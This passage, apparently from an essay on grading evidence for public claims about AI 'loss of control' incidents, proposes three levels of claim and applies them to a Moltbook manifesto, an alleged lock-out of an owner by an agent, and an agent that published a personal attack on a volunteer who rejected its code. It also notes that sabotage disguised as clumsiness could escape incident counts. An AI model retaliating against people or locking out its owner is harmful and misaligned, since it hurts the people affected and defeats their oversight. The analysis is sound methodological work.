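Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say this could reflect worse behavior, wider use of agents or a change in what people report. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) later reported that July's total was almost double June's, and Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件* (2026) gave the figures as 306 and 158. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues had counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, about the same daily rate as in July. July therefore wasn't a record, unless the Observatory has changed its method.

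### Three levels of public claim

Most people who see a hostile post can't run 300 trials before writing about it, but they can match their wording to the evidence they have. Like the list of evidence, the following levels are a proposal. They develop the idea of including a report's uncertainty in the report itself.

| Level | Evidence needed | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Somebody saw the post | "An account on Moltbook posted this. Nobody knows who or what wrote it." |
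| Lead to investigate | Some sign of danger beyond the words themselves, and a record that could settle the matter | "A user reports that an agent did this. It is unconfirmed, and these logs would settle it." |
| Warning | Known provenance for the claim, plus either a confirmed harmful act or hostility that recurs at a measured rate under neutral instructions | "This agent did this, under these conditions and this often. People who use it should take this precaution." |

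The level depends only on the evidence, while the stakes affect whom to tell and how quickly. If a lead concerns an agent with access to somebody's bank account, that person should hear about it at once, even if the public doesn't need to.

A lead should also have a time limit, perhaps a month. If no record appears by then, whoever published the lead should say so and treat the story as a curiosity again. Otherwise, a story that nobody can confirm keeps circulating as "under investigation" long after the investigation has stopped.

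Anyone who makes a claim at any level should correct it if it turns out to be wrong. The correction should appear where the claim appeared, at least as prominently, and say which part was wrong. This also applies to claims that turn out to be too weak. Someone who called a post a curiosity and then learns that an agent acted on it should tell the same audience.

### Grading the manifesto, the lock-out and the Shambaugh case

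| Evidence | "TOTAL PURGE" | Lock-out | Attack on Shambaugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Unknown | Owner's account only | Persona file from an anonymous operator, several models |
| Real cause | None known | Account and spam were real, threat of deactivation unconfirmed | Shambaugh had rejected the agent's code |
| Neutral instructions | No test | No test | No test, but the persona file was mild |
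| Rate | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Other contexts | Unknown | Unknown | Similar conduct by an agent on Wikipedia |
| Action | None known | Alleged | Published a personal attack |
| Advance statement | None | None | None |
| Level | Curiosity | Lead at first, now a curiosity | Warning about unsupervised agents |

The manifesto is a curiosity because its words are the only evidence. It could become a warning sign if somebody found that the account had a neutral persona file and that the same model wrote similar things in repeated trials. That would show that the model calls for human extinction at a certain rate, but not that it had a plan.

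The reported lock-out was a reasonable lead in early February, because it involved more than an agent's words, and the computer's records could have confirmed or refuted it. But PauseAI worded it as a warning. Ten months later, no records seem to have appeared, so it is no longer a reasonable lead. A fair description now would be "an unconfirmed story, probably a prank".

The Shambaugh case justifies a warning, as long as the writer doesn't claim too much. By Shambaugh's odds, there is a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction. A safer warning would be, "An AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who rejected its code, and its operator denies ordering it." The attack and the denial both happened, so this statement is true if an agent did it, which has a 95% chance by the same odds. That is enough to advise people to read what their agents write before it goes online.

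The Shambaugh case isn't enough to support a warning about a particular model, because the operator switched among several models and nobody has repeated the episode with neutral instructions. The Observatory gave the case its only score of 8, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that further investigation appears to rule out malicious prompting. That conclusion relies heavily on the operator's own account. They also describe the agent as trying to make Shambaugh give up "control over a major software resource", when it had asked him to accept one small change.

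### When the records are missing

Provenance is often impossible to establish on an open platform. Li reports that the Network Contagion Research Institute studied about 47,000 early posts on Moltbook and concluded that telling human from AI authorship there was "fundamentally ambiguous". A standard that requires provenance will therefore never count most Moltbook posts as warning signs, including any that came from a hostile model.

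That is a real drawback, but researchers can get around part of it. Without knowing who wrote the manifesto, they can test whether popular models write such things by setting up their own agents, choosing the persona files and keeping every log. Platforms could also help by having an agent's software attach the model's name and a hash of the persona file to each post. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so the owner could keep the file private and still prove later which version the agent had used. Because a person could attach the same code to a post written by hand, the company that runs the model would also have to sign its output.

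AI companies hold the logs needed to settle the most serious cases. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes a September Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes, and that the problem was "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". Even the companies may miss some episodes. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do. In the Philadelphia case, about two months passed before the police heard about the false tip.

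The Observatory wants companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents. Until they do, an outsider can publish a lead, naming the missing log and asking the company to release it. If the company denies that anything happened but keeps the log private, its denial doesn't settle the matter either. Withholding the log is only weak evidence of guilt, because companies keep harmless logs private too.

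### Strictness and speed

A strict standard can easily become an excuse for dismissal, because someone who doesn't want to hear about a danger can always ask for one more control or a larger sample. The Observatory's rules carry some of this risk. Under them, a grader who is in doubt must choose "mundane error", so sabotage that looked like clumsiness would never be counted. The rules also exclude long role-play about breaking free, though an agent might occasionally produce it just before trying to break free. These rules are sensible for a public count, but someone should keep the rejected reports and check them against later events.

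The low grade "curiosity" means that nobody has shown where the post came from, not that the post is fake. Calling the post harmless is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

Another objection is that posts go viral faster than people can check them. Stewart was quick, but the private-communication screenshots had already spread for about a day before he published his findings. But people can call a post a curiosity in the first minute, because that takes no checking. In the next ten minutes they can look for the original post, see whether the account's owner is selling something, and ask the owner for the persona file. Only people who want to issue a warning about a model need the slower tests. If someone might be in immediate danger, such as an owner whose agent is emptying an account, the person who notices should contact the owner directly before worrying about the wording.

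### The same standard for debunkers

People who call a post fake are also making a claim about where it came from. They don't need to investigate to say that nobody has shown a model wrote it. The suspicion that a person may have staged it, because the owner sells a messaging app, is a reason to investigate further, and Stewart's findings about two of the screenshots support it. To say that a person wrote the post, they need evidence of its origin, just as they would to say that an AI wrote it. Stewart's individual findings meet this standard, but some later retellings of them don't.

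Figures need a denominator, whichever side they support. Alexander's estimate that the swarm was 95% fake was a guess, not based on a count. Li had far better data but still overstated what it showed. The paper's abstract calls the viral stories "overwhelmingly human-driven", although the timing of the account behind the first anti-human post fell in the ambiguous middle range. Li also writes that the screenshots Stewart traced had fueled headlines about AI consciousness, but the three Stewart checked were about private communication.

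Debunkers can also say in advance what would prove them wrong. Someone who calls an agent's threats role-play could ask its owner to delete the persona file and publish what the agent writes over the following week. If the threats continue, the debunker should report that to the same readers.
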